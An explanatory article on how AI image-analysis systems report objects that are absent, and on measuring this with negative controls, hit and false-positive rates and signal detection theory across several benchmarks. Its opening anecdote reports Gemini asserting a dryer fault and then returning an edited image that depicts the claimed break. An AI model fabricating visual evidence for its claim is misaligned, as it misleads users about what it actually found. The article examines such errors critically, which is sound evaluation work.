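# Fabricated detections in AI image analysis: how expectation produces false positives and how negative controls test for them

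## What counts as a fabricated detection

A fabricated detection occurs when an AI system that analyses images reports an object that is not in the image. The *target* is the object the user asks the system to find. Such systems look for targets such as pedestrians in front of a car, tumours in a scan or malaria parasites in a blood smear. The word "fabricated" does not imply an intent to deceive. These errors often come from *expectation*, which here means anything other than visible evidence of the target that makes a system more likely to report it. For example, a system can be more likely to report a sink if the image shows a kitchen or if the user's question assumes there is a sink.

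TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* described a Reddit user who uploaded a photograph of the inside of a broken dryer to Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Gemini confidently answered that the heating element had a break in it. The user could not see any break and asked Gemini to point to it with an arrow. Gemini returned an edited picture with an arrow and a coil that now looked broken.

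This is one person's account from a forum thread, and it doesn't establish whether the heating element was intact. If the coil had snapped somewhere out of the camera's view, the diagnosis was correct, but the photograph still did not support it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls an error "intrinsic" if the image shows that the named thing is absent, and "extrinsic" if the image cannot settle whether it exists. Both fit the definition above because it concerns the image, not the dryer. For their collection of faulty image descriptions in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) likewise had annotators mark any factual claim they could not verify from the picture.

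The dryer story contains two failures that need different checks. The first was a false report in text, which the user could check against the original photograph. The second was an altered image. Commenters in the thread explained that an AI image editor regenerates the whole picture instead of drawing on top of it, so a request for an arrow pointing at a broken coil can produce the broken coil as well. That explanation is plausible, though the article offers no test of it. Either way, the edited picture is not evidence for the report, because Gemini produced it after the report, in response to a request that assumed the report was true. TechRadar attributed the episode to eagerness to please, but one thread cannot establish that motive.

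### How a system takes a request and returns a result

The oldest of the three relevant designs is the detector with a fixed list of classes. Its developers choose the list before training, often using the 80 everyday categories of COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The user supplies an image without a text prompt, and the detector returns boxes, each with a class from the list and a confidence score. To find dogs, the user keeps only the boxes labelled "dog". Finding something that isn't on the list, such as a broken heating element, requires a different detector.

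An *open-vocabulary detector* removes that limit. The user supplies the picture and a free-text phrase naming the target, such as "broken heating element". The detector draws boxes around the regions that best match the phrase and scores each box.

A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. The user can ask it a yes-or-no question or request a description or the coordinates of a box. Gemini worked as a VLM when it named the break and as an image editor when it returned the picture. A VLM's answer usually comes without a confidence score, which makes it hard to compare with a detector's. Mean average precision, the standard measure of detector performance, needs a score for every box, so *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) could not apply it directly to the VLMs under test and sorts their errors by type instead.

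A *confidence score* is a number, usually between 0 and 1, used to rank a detector's boxes. A *threshold* is the score below which the user discards a box. Suppose a user gives an open-vocabulary detector the prompt "stapler" and a photograph of a desk with no stapler on it, and the detector produces three boxes with scores of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.12. At a threshold of 0.70 it returns nothing, which is correct. At 0.50 it returns one stapler, and at 0.10 it returns three. Because the result depends on the threshold, a statement that a detector "found" something is incomplete without it.

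The right threshold depends on the purpose. Adeniji (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite*, kept every box that scored 0.10 or more, to collect as many candidate detections as possible and study the errors among them. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, compared programs that flag false object mentions in captions. They chose a tolerable error rate and, on a separate calibration set, adjusted each program's threshold until it wrongly flagged 10% of the true mentions. This let them compare programs with quite different scoring scales.

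A score of 0.62 doesn't necessarily mean there is a 62% chance that the stapler is there. Scores can also rank boxes in the wrong order. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for sorting detector errors, lists false boxes that outscore true ones among the faults that lower a detector's performance. No threshold can then remove the false box and keep the true one. A yes-or-no answer from a VLM doesn't give the user a threshold to adjust.

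### Misnamed objects, misplaced boxes and wrong attributes

Much of the research literature uses an older and broader term, *object hallucination*, which comes from work on automatic image captions. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) used it for captions that name objects missing from the scene, such as a nonexistent bench under a woman talking on her phone. On their main test set, 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions named at least one such object, depending on the captioning model.

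The term "hallucination" has since broadened. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), it has no consensus definition, and the share of papers that define it has fallen steadily since 2021. The 2022 survey covers both non-existent and "inaccurate" objects. In *HalDec-Bench* (2025), the "object" category means misidentification, as when a caption calls a dog a cat. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies that same mistake as a wrong attribute and has a separate category for objects that do not exist. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count different errors, so a reader has to check the categories before comparing them.

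TIDE, a toolbox by Bolya and colleagues, uses *intersection over union* (IoU) to distinguish types of detector error. IoU is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted 50 pixels sideways from the other, share 5,000 square pixels and cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. By default, TIDE treats a box of the right class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 as a *localization error*, meaning that the detector found the object but drew the box badly. A box with an IoU of at least 0.5 around an object of another class is a *classification error*. A box whose IoU with every real object is at most 0.1 is a *background error*, which the toolbox describes as "hallucinated".

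Background errors and fabricated detections overlap but are not the same, because TIDE evaluates individual boxes, while a fabricated detection is defined over the whole image. If a desk holds one stapler and the detector draws a second stapler box on bare wood, the second box is a background error, but the report that the image contains a stapler is still true. The report is also true if the only box on the stapler is badly placed.

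Attributes are harder to classify because the target depends on the user's request. Describing a red car as blue is an attribute error if the user was looking for cars, but a fabricated detection if the user was looking for a *blue car* and the image has none. Medical findings and mechanical faults can fit either category. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* classes a report of inflammation in a normal medical image as a non-existent object and a report of acute bleeding on a normal CT scan as a wrong state, although the two examples are hard to tell apart. Similarly, the dryer's heating element was in the photograph and "broken" describes its state, but the user was looking for a fault, so the fault was the target.

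Whether mistaking a newspaper for a magazine counts as a fabricated detection depends on what the user asked. Suppose a photograph shows a newspaper on a table and no magazine. If the user asks for a description and the model writes "a magazine on a table", the model has given a real object the wrong name. If the user asks whether there is a magazine in the image and the model answers yes, it has reported an absent target, which meets the definition of a fabricated detection even though the newspaper resembles a magazine. The resemblance helps explain the error, but someone searching ten thousand photographs for magazines would still get a false result.

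Human judges have trouble with the boundary too. Mickus and colleagues separated "invention", where the thing described is not in the image, from "mischaracterization", where it is present but described wrongly, such as a taxi called a bus. Confusion between these two labels was one of the main sources of disagreement between their annotators' labels and the ones they had expected. It seems sensible for a tester to count the magazine as a fabricated detection and record that the image held a *confusable object*, something that looks like the absent target.

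Such look-alikes produce many errors. In *PVFH-Bench*, the source of the newspaper example, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) selected 258 COCO photographs and paired an object in each with a similar-looking object that was absent. They then asked ten VLMs, five of them also in a reasoning mode, whether the absent object was in the image. Average accuracy was 77.78%, ranging from 62.79% for Gemma-3-4B-IT to 84.11% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B. The benchmark has no matching set of plain yes-or-no questions about absent objects that resemble nothing in the picture, so these figures alone cannot show how much of the error comes from the resemblance. Some of the error may also come from disagreement over what a word covers, although the selection rules required that the two names could not both apply to the same object.

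A caption can name an object without claiming that it is present. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" does not claim that any people are there. Captions also name objects in negations ("no cars are visible"), depictions ("a painting of a ship") and hedges ("possibly a remote control"). Hsu and colleagues found that these four kinds of mention made up 1.3% of the object mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open VLM, and between 4.2% and 5.0% of those by four newer models. The metric that Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018 counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations. Only an assertion that the target is present should count. Testers need to write down a rule for hedged answers before the test begins; Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to accept them.

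### Four outcomes and two rates

Each image in a test either contains the target or does not, and the system either reports the target or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for an invented test where the target is a stapler and the images are 300 photographs of desks.

| | System reports a stapler | System reports no stapler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stapler in the image | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
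| No stapler in the image | 30 false positives | 170 correct rejections | 200 |

The *hit rate* is the share of target-present images where the system reports the target, here 90 / (90 + 10) = 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of target-absent images where it does, here 30 / (30 + 170) = 15%. Each rate uses one row of the table. People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of reports that are wrong. In this table that share is 30 out of 120, or 25%, and it would change if the test included more photographs with staplers. Some detector studies instead count false boxes per image, so three false boxes on one desk count three times.

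Calculating either rate requires knowing what is in the pictures. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked the answer key of POPE, a widely used benchmark that tests whether VLMs can tell if a given object is in a COCO photograph. Two people relabelled all 500 images. Where the official answer was "yes", the object was missing in 9.3% of cases, and in another 13.8% the labellers could not settle the answer, for example whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Where the official answer was "no", 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% unclear. After the corrections, the number of false positives almost doubled for most of the 17 VLMs in the study on the part of the benchmark that picks absent objects at random. Some answers previously counted as hits, such as "yes" to a motorcycle when the picture showed a scooter, were fabricated detections.

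Many informal tests leave out the bottom row of the table. Someone runs the system on photographs of staplers and reports the percentage it got right. That percentage is the hit rate, and a program that always prints "yes" will score 100%. Real models can come close to this. *reading into vlm hallucinations using the jacobian lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes to a question about a lamp for all 39 photographs with a lamp and all 39 without one. Adding more photographs of staplers makes the estimate of the hit rate more precise, but filling in the bottom row requires images known to lack the target (*negative controls*).

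In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every model scored above 90% on questions about objects that were present, with an average of 97.36%, so a test limited to those questions would have found almost nothing wrong. Neuhaus and Hein's corrected counts show that a model can do well on present objects and much worse on absent ones. In those counts, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO had the highest hit rate of the 17 models (99.8%) and also the highest false-positive rate (20.6%). PaliGemma2-3B had a hit rate of 90.1% but a false-positive rate of only 2.9%. A buyer who looked only at hit rates would pick the first model. Measuring both rates also lets a tester begin to separate how well a model tells apart images with and without the object (its *sensitivity*) from how readily it answers yes (its *criterion*).

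## Poor discrimination versus readiness to say yes

Poor discrimination and saying yes too readily both raise the false-positive rate. Requiring more evidence before each yes helps when a system says yes too readily, but a system that cannot discriminate needs retraining or replacing. *Signal detection theory* can measure the two problems separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* describes it as a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as whether a medical test result indicates disease.

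### Two distributions and a cut-off

The theory assumes that each image gives the system an amount of evidence for the target, expressed as a single number. Desks with a stapler tend to give more evidence than desks without one, but the amounts vary. A stapler half hidden under paper gives little, and a black tape dispenser may give a lot. The amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for desks with a stapler and one for desks without. The system's answer is yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. In an open-vocabulary detector, the cut-off is the user's threshold. A VLM has no visible cut-off, so a tester has to infer one from its answers.

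In the standard version of the model, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for a memory task, both curves are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The target-present curve has its mean at d'/2 and the target-absent curve at −d'/2, so d' is the distance between them. The cut-off sits at c, measured from the midpoint. The hit rate H and the false-positive rate F are then the shares of the two curves that lie above the cut-off:

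H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Its inverse, z, turns a proportion back into a distance in standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Applying z to both equations and solving them gives the two measures:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

A d' of 0 means that the system answers yes equally often whether or not the target is present. A negative c means a bias towards answering yes, and a positive c means a bias towards answering no. In the stapler test above, H was 0.90 and F was 0.15, with z values of 1.28 and −1.04. So d' = 1.28 + 1.04 = 2.32, and c = −0.5 × (1.28 − 1.04) = −0.12, a slight bias towards yes.

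The same calculation gives d' of about 3.7 and c of about −1.0 for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, and d' of about 3.2 and c of +0.3 for PaliGemma2-3B, the two models compared at the end of the last section. InternVL2.5 has seven times the false-positive rate of PaliGemma2 but seems to discriminate at least as well. The main difference is that it answers yes much more readily. These values are rough because the rates are averages over three sets of questions and because d' is sensitive to small changes when the hit rate is near 100%. A hit rate of 99.5% instead of 99.8% would lower InternVL2.5's d' to 3.4.

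The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1 because z is infinite. A common fix is to replace x yes answers out of n with (x + 0.5)/(n + 1), which is equivalent to adding one trial and counting it as half a yes. Zhou (2026) needed this correction in *FearCaut-Qwen* for a system built on the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B that marks unsafe buildings "Red" in photographs taken after an earthquake. It marked 10 of 37 unsafe buildings Red and none of the 28 others. The corrected rates are 10.5/38 = 0.276 and 0.5/29 = 0.017, which give a d' of 1.52 and a c of +1.35. The system could tell the buildings apart to some extent but had a strong bias against marking them Red. A single false alarm among the 28 would have lowered d' to about 1.03, so a small test with a rate of 0 or 1 gives only a rough estimate.

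Zhou then changed the model's internal activations along a direction associated with fear, and the system marked 75.7% of the unsafe buildings Red. Its criterion (c) fell by 1.52 and its sensitivity (d') by 0.49. Those figures imply that false alarms rose from 0 to 10 of the 28. The extra hits came from a greater readiness to mark buildings Red, with no sign of better discrimination.

### One model, two kinds of question

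The LessWrong experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, from July 2026, shows a problem that arises when the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both reach 100%. The model answered yes to the lamp question on all 39 photographs with a lamp and all 39 without. Both corrected rates are therefore 39.5/40 = 0.9875, and z(0.9875) is 2.24, so d' = 0 and c = −2.24. Taken at face value, a d' of 0 means the model cannot see lamps at all.

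The author then asked the model a different question about the photographs without lamps: "Which of these is in the image: a lamp or a dog?" One of the two objects was always in the picture. Each question was asked in both orders, for a total of 78 trials, so that a habit of choosing the first option couldn't help. By exact match, the model was right on 75. On two more it answered "Dalmatian", which is a dog, so a fair count is 77. The one real mistake was calling a phone a car, which suggests that the pairs were not always a lamp and a dog.

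A forced-choice score needs its own conversion to d'. Suppose the model compares its evidence for each option and picks the larger. The evidence for the present object averages d'/2 and the evidence for the absent one −d'/2, so the difference averages d'. Subtracting one noisy quantity from another adds their variances, which makes the standard deviation of the difference √2. The model is right whenever the difference is above zero, and this happens with probability Φ(d'/√2). Therefore

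d' = √2 × z(proportion correct)

A score of 75 out of 78 is a proportion of 0.962, which gives a z of 1.77 and a d' of about 2.5. Crediting the Dalmatians raises d' to about 3.2. Any general readiness to say yes adds the same amount to both options, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

The zero from the yes-or-no test is a ceiling effect. A model with a true d' of 2.5 and a cut-off at −3.5 would say yes to about 98.75% of photographs without a lamp and to practically every photograph with one. Given 39 photographs of each kind, it would most likely say yes to all of them. A model that ignores the image would produce the same result, so the test can't distinguish the two. The criterion of −2.24 is the lowest value that 39 photographs of each kind allow, not a real estimate of the model's criterion. With 390 of each, saying yes to every photograph would give −3.02.

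When hit rates are near their ceiling, a reluctance to say yes can look like good discrimination. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), language models had to say whether they had made up a word pair or been given it, and their hit rates were near the maximum. With z(H) fixed, d' and c both depended only on the false-alarm rate, so a model that rarely claimed authorship appeared to discriminate well.

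The LessWrong author also examined LLaVA's internal activity with the Jacobian lens, a tool that converts the activity at one layer of a network into scores for each of the 32,000 entries in the model's vocabulary. The author applied it at the roughly 576 positions in the prompt that hold the image and recorded the rank of the relevant word, with rank 1 the strongest. The median rank was 16 for objects in the photograph, 111 for the absent lamp when the question asked about it, and 430 for absent objects that the question did not mention. So the model's internal state distinguished present from absent objects even though every answer was yes. The gap between 430 and 111 suggests that naming an object makes its word easier to read at the image positions, whatever the picture shows. The question came before the image in these tests, so the word could influence those positions. The logit lens,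 an older and simpler tool, gave the same ordering.

The author thinks a yes-bias swamps a correct internal signal, but one of the post's own measurements complicates this. The author tracked how strongly the model leaned towards yes at each layer, at the point where it chooses its answer, and the curves for present and absent objects were almost the same. If the model just had a very low cut-off for saying yes, a lamp in the image should still push it further towards yes than an absent one. The near-identical curves suggest that much of the evidence at the image positions never reached the yes-or-no answer. In that case, the model separates present from absent objects well when processing the image but poorly when answering, and moving the cut-off would not help much.

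The post is also limited evidence, because it is informal and covers 39 images and one small model from 2023. Every forced choice included an object that was present, so the model could succeed by recognising the dog and ignoring the lamp. Its d' of 2.5 measures how well it tells a present object from an absent one, which is easier than deciding whether a lamp is there at all. A closer comparison would show the model two photographs and ask which contains a lamp. Forced choice is also better suited to diagnosing the system than to using it, because a model that must choose between a lamp and a dog has no correct answer for an empty room.

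Another way around the ceiling is to record the probability the model gave to "yes" instead of the answer itself. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with language models that judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. With a plain prompt, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. Laubrock could still estimate d' from the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human one. The formula is the forced-choice one with AUC in place of proportion correct. The same method would show directly whether the yes answers about the lamp photographs carried any information.

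### How general is the lean towards yes?

*HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests models' readiness to say yes. Its "Yes Percentage Difference" is the share of questions a model answers with yes minus the share for which yes is correct. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored +0.27 and GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, scored +0.066. InstructBLIP scored −0.13, so it said yes less often than was correct. The measure does not capture discrimination, so random guessing scored 0.08, close to GPT-4V.

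Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, looked for a cause in the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model answered yes more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where about half the correct answers are yes. In the last quarter of its layers, a large share of its *attention* (the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes) went to the fixed text that precedes the image and carries little information. Moving that attention to the image and the question substantially reduced the number of yes answers and more than doubled the share of question pairs answered correctly on one benchmark. Moving it to the question alone helped more than moving it to the image alone, which is evidence against the idea that the only problem is too little attention to the image. The better scores don't prove better discrimination,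 because a model that almost always answers yes will also improve on balanced pairs if only its threshold for answering yes rises. The changes also affected yes-or-no answers much more than other kinds of output, so a bias toward yes measured this way may not carry over to captions.

No work on newer VLMs repeats the lamp experiment, but some uses the same measures. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, whether two photographs showed the same individual animal. The criterion was negative for 17 of the 18, and the models said yes more readily as the pairs got harder. The average d' was only 0.40 on randomly chosen pairs. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, a successor to the model in the lamp experiment, had a d' of 0 and an accuracy of 50%, which is what a model would score by giving every pair the same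 answer.

Rayeed and colleagues also built pairs in which the different animals looked alike and the two photographs of the same animal did not. On these pairs, 17 of the 18 models had a negative d', meaning that they answered "same" more often when the animals were different than when they were the same. A bias towards yes cannot cause this, as Laubrock explains for text judgments, because it shifts the answers to all items alike. The evidence the models used must have favoured the wrong answer. Confusable objects may mislead a model in a similar way, and raising the cut-off would then remove correct reports faster than false ones.

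VLMs do not always lean towards yes. According to *VaPR* (2025), versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured yes on a benchmark of paired images and questions, but tended to favour no after further training on preferred and rejected answers. Zhou's earthquake system, also built on Qwen2.5-VL, leaned towards no from the start. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that question wording changed text-only models' answers a great deal, but found no systematic bias towards agreeing. A tester therefore has to measure the criterion for each system and task rather than assume its direction.

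Some evidence also suggests that a newer model discriminates better when it sees the alternatives together. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B multiple-choice questions about bird photographs, then split each into separate yes-or-no questions and took the option with the highest probability of yes. This cancels a uniform lean towards yes, because only the ranking of the options counts. When the options were equally short, accuracy was still lower on the separate questions (51.3%) than on multiple choice (61.0%). Comparing the options could therefore explain part of the gap between the two formats in the lamp experiment. But option length can bias multiple choice. When the correct option was shorter than the others, the model scored 26.6% on multiple choice and 69.1% on the separate questions.

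### What an expectation might change

An expectation can raise the false-positive rate by lowering the cut-off. Told that there is probably a stapler on the desk, a system may accept weaker evidence for one. Alternatively, the expectation may leave the cut-off alone and add to the evidence on target-absent trials, for instance if an office scene makes a tape dispenser register as more stapler-like. Suppose a new prompt doubles the false-positive rate in the stapler test from 15% to 30%. The photographs without staplers can't show which of these happened. The hit rate under the same prompt can:

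| | Hit rate | False-positive rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | −0.12 |
| New prompt lowers the cut-off | 96.4% | 30% | 2.32 | −0.63 |
| New prompt adds evidence only where there is no stapler | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

A lower cut-off accepts more real staplers as well as more false ones, so d' stays the same. Extra evidence on desks without staplers leaves the hit rate unchanged and lowers d'. In both cases c changes. The cut-off does not move in the last row, but c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which has shifted. With 100 staplers, the two cases differ only in whether 10 are missed or about 4, so a real test needs more photographs.

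The target-present trials have to use the same prompt as the target-absent trials because the criterion changes with the wording. Laubrock tested six open base models and their trained versions with a prompt that stated what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising that share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it did not move, because the model was already giving nearly every text the same answer. Across all 72, the criterion shifted by 1.19 on average, while d' changed by an average of 0.14 in no consistent direction. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. These were text judgments by models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, but the same seems likely for questions about images. Combining a hit rate from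 a neutral question with a false-positive rate from one that assumes the target is present does not give a meaningful d'.

Even a complete set of trials can't show whether an expectation lowered the cut-off or added the same amount of evidence to every image, with or without the target, because both raise the hit and false-alarm rates in the same way. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, a 2015 paper on human perception, Witt, Taylor and colleagues warn that a real change in what people perceive can therefore appear as a change in the bias measure, c. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, for example, found that people who imagined the pattern they were looking for became readier to report it. The shift in c could mean that they relaxed their standard, or that the imagined pattern added to what they saw.

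A researcher can look inside a neural network for the added evidence. In the lamp experiment, naming an absent object moved its word from a median rank of 430 to 111 at the image positions, which hints at such evidence. To tell whether this hurts discrimination, a researcher would also have to compare the ranks of present objects with and without their names in the question.

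## Expectations learned from training images

A model learns some expectations from its training images and captions, before a user types anything. One kind comes from *co-occurrence*, the tendency of certain objects, such as tables and chairs, to appear together. Another concerns the parts an object usually has, such as an airliner's engines.

### Predicting a chair from a table

Suppose a model recognises tables perfectly but cannot recognise chairs. Its training set has 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a table. Chairs appear in 900 of the photographs with a table and in 450 of the 9,000 without one. If the model always answers "no chair", it is wrong on all 1,350 photographs with a chair, or 13.5% of the set. If it answers "chair" whenever it finds a table and "no chair" otherwise, it is wrong on the 100 photographs with a table but no chair and the 450 with a chair but no table,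 or 5.5%. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, which pushes it towards the second rule. On a test made up only of photographs with tables but no chairs, that rule has a false-positive rate of 100%.

Real models do get some evidence from the chair itself, but they need less of it when there is a table. With a table, the odds of a chair are 900 to 100, or 9 to 1. Suppose the visible evidence is five times as likely without a chair as with one. The odds fall to 9 × 1/5 = 1.8 to 1, which is a 64% chance of a chair, so "yes" is still the better guess. Without a table, the odds start at 1 to 19, and "yes" is the better guess only if the evidence favours a chair by more than 19 to 1. In signal detection theory terms, the table lowers the cut-off for answering "yes".

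This reasoning is sound as long as new photographs resemble the training set. It goes wrong, for example, in a warehouse that stores tables and chairs in separate rooms. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) give a similar account in *ORIC*, in which models base their answers on the scene when the evidence for the object itself is weak. They add that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards guesses over answers that express uncertainty.

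### A search for misleading photographs

A benchmark of a few hundred photographs can reveal only the associations those photographs test. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched ReLAION-5B, a collection of several billion web images, for pictures that make a VLM report an object that isn't there. The search covered 380 kinds of object and three VLMs, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT.

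For each object, a language model first wrote 50 descriptions of scenes likely to fool a VLM, without naming the object or its parts. In one version of the method, these descriptions served directly as search queries. In the other, an image generator started from each description and adjusted the picture to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −log p(yes) − log(1 − s)

Here p(yes) is the probability that the VLM gives to "yes" when asked if it can see the object, and s is the confidence of a separate open-vocabulary detector, OWLv2, that the object is there. A picture with p(yes) = 0.9 and s = 0.05 has a low L of 0.16. The second term stops the generator from simply drawing the object, because a picture that plainly shows it might have p(yes) = 0.99 and s = 0.9, which gives a higher L of 2.31.

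The program then fetched the 20 closest real photographs for each query and kept those where the VLM answered yes and the detector's score was very low. To rule out isolated errors, it fetched 50 photographs similar to each one kept, dropped near-duplicates, applied the same two tests and clustered those that passed.

The search produced more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Many of the associations are easy to understand. PaliGemma reported a cello in pictures of sheet music and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, on empty mountainsides. The generated queries led to stranger cases, such as a leopard in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this may be due to "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern. If so, the association came from a shared word and did not require training images of leopards near beads.

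Because the researchers relied on a detector to determine whether the object was absent, some of these apparent errors could be correct answers. They checked 10 images for each of the 380 objects from one PaliGemma search and found the object in 5.2% of the images, with another 7.8% ambiguous. They also checked 137 apparent false positives by PaliGemma on POPE, the benchmark whose answer key Neuhaus and Hein corrected, and found the object in 25.5% of those images.

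The 950,000 images cannot be used to calculate a false-positive rate because the search kept only failures. Their effect on other models is more informative. On average, the images also produced false detections 11% of the time in Llama 3.2-VL, 18% in Qwen2-VL-72B and 60% in one model from the Prismatic family. These models had similar hit rates on ordinary photographs (80%, 85% and 83%), so the gap reflects differences in how well they discriminate more than in how readily they answer yes. Size made little difference, as the rate of false detections was 19% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL.

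The researchers built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL had reported an absent object. Two people checked that the object was absent from each of its 1,341 photographs. PaliGemma2-3B, which had a false-positive rate of 2.9% on the corrected POPE, reported the absent object in 59.1% of these photographs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 23.3%. The photographs were chosen to be hard, so a user should expect fewer errors on ordinary ones. But the results show that a low false-positive rate on one set of negative controls doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

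Augustin and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma to answer "no" on images from the search and "yes" on photographs that contained the objects. Accuracy on DASH-B, where half the images contain the object, rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. The model improved on both halves, so it had not just learned to say "no" more often. Its performance elsewhere fell slightly, including a drop from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE and slightly worse captions.

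### Objects that the scene wrongly suggests

A tester can also keep the photographs and change the question. Li and colleagues built 1,000 questions about absent objects in COCO photographs, with CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image, choosing the absent objects that matched each picture best. In one of their examples, GPT-5 correctly said that a baseball field had no car on it but reported a ball that was not there. They also ran a version in which the absent objects were random. The false-positive rates were:

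| Model | Random absent object | Absent object that suits the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-9B | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3 | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 14.5% | 47.0% |

The last row shows an open-vocabulary detector at a threshold of 0.25. GPT-5 correctly reported 81.5% of randomly chosen objects that were present. Together with its two false-positive rates, this hit rate gives a d' of about 2.7 for the random absent objects and 1.9 for the suggested ones. A lower cut-off for reporting an object in scenes that suggest it can produce this fall in d', because the test pairs those scenes only with absent objects.

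CLIP scores rise with resemblance as well as context, which makes these results harder to interpret. One question in a pilot version was about a sheep in a field where there was only a cow. A sheep suits the field but also looks somewhat like a cow, so it is a confusable object too. Li and colleagues sorted by cause the failures that persisted under four wordings of the question. For each of the three best models, they attributed 23 to 25 failures to the scene as a whole, 14 to 19 to objects that usually occur together and 8 to 11 to an almost complete set with one member missing. Their classification covers missed objects that didn't suit the scene as well as fabricated detections.

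Reinforcement learning on 600 questions of this type also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's false-positive rate on the benchmark from 15.3% to 10.2% and slightly raised its hit rate, from 74.6% to 75.9%. Its d' therefore rose from about 1.7 to about 2.0. The test photographs were new to the model but came from COCO, as the training photographs did.

### Missing parts

Tables without chairs are uncommon, but most people have seen one, whereas hardly anyone has seen an airliner without engines and few training images show one. Guo, Qian and colleagues argue in *MissingBench-Verified* (July 2026) that this makes the expectation of engines on an airliner stronger than the expectation of chairs at a table. Their test used 118 photographs from which they had removed an essential part of a familiar object. They made most of the edits with Nano Banana 2, an AI image editor, and the rest with a manual eraser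 tool, then discarded edits that had failed or looked unnatural.

Ten VLMs had to say whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, they chose one of the two "visible" answers on 93.2% to 98.3% of trials. On the edited ones, "not visible" was the correct answer:

| Model | Not visible (correct) | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
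| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.3% | 2.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.5% | 9.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 52.5% | 0.8% | 46.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.2% | 24.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 48.3% | 22.0% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

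Claude has the highest false-positive rate of the ten models, 55.9%, if both "visible" answers count as fabricated detections, but the lowest if only "clearly visible" counts. Counting "visible but hard to see" as an error is fair, because it claims that the part is in the picture. But the test offered no "cannot tell" option, so a model that had failed to find an expected part may have used this answer as a hedge. If Claude seldom gave this answer for the original images, it would be a useful warning that a part might be missing. Guo and colleagues combined the two "visible" answers for the originals, so their figures don't show how often Claude gave each one.

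With both answers counted as yes, the photographs before editing give each model's hit rate, and those after editing give its false-positive rate. Claude had a hit rate of 98.3% and a false-positive rate of 55.9%, which correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 2.0 and a response bias (c) of −1.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had rates of 94.9% and 24.6%, for a d' of about 2.3 and a c of −0.5. The two models differ mostly in how readily they say a part is visible.

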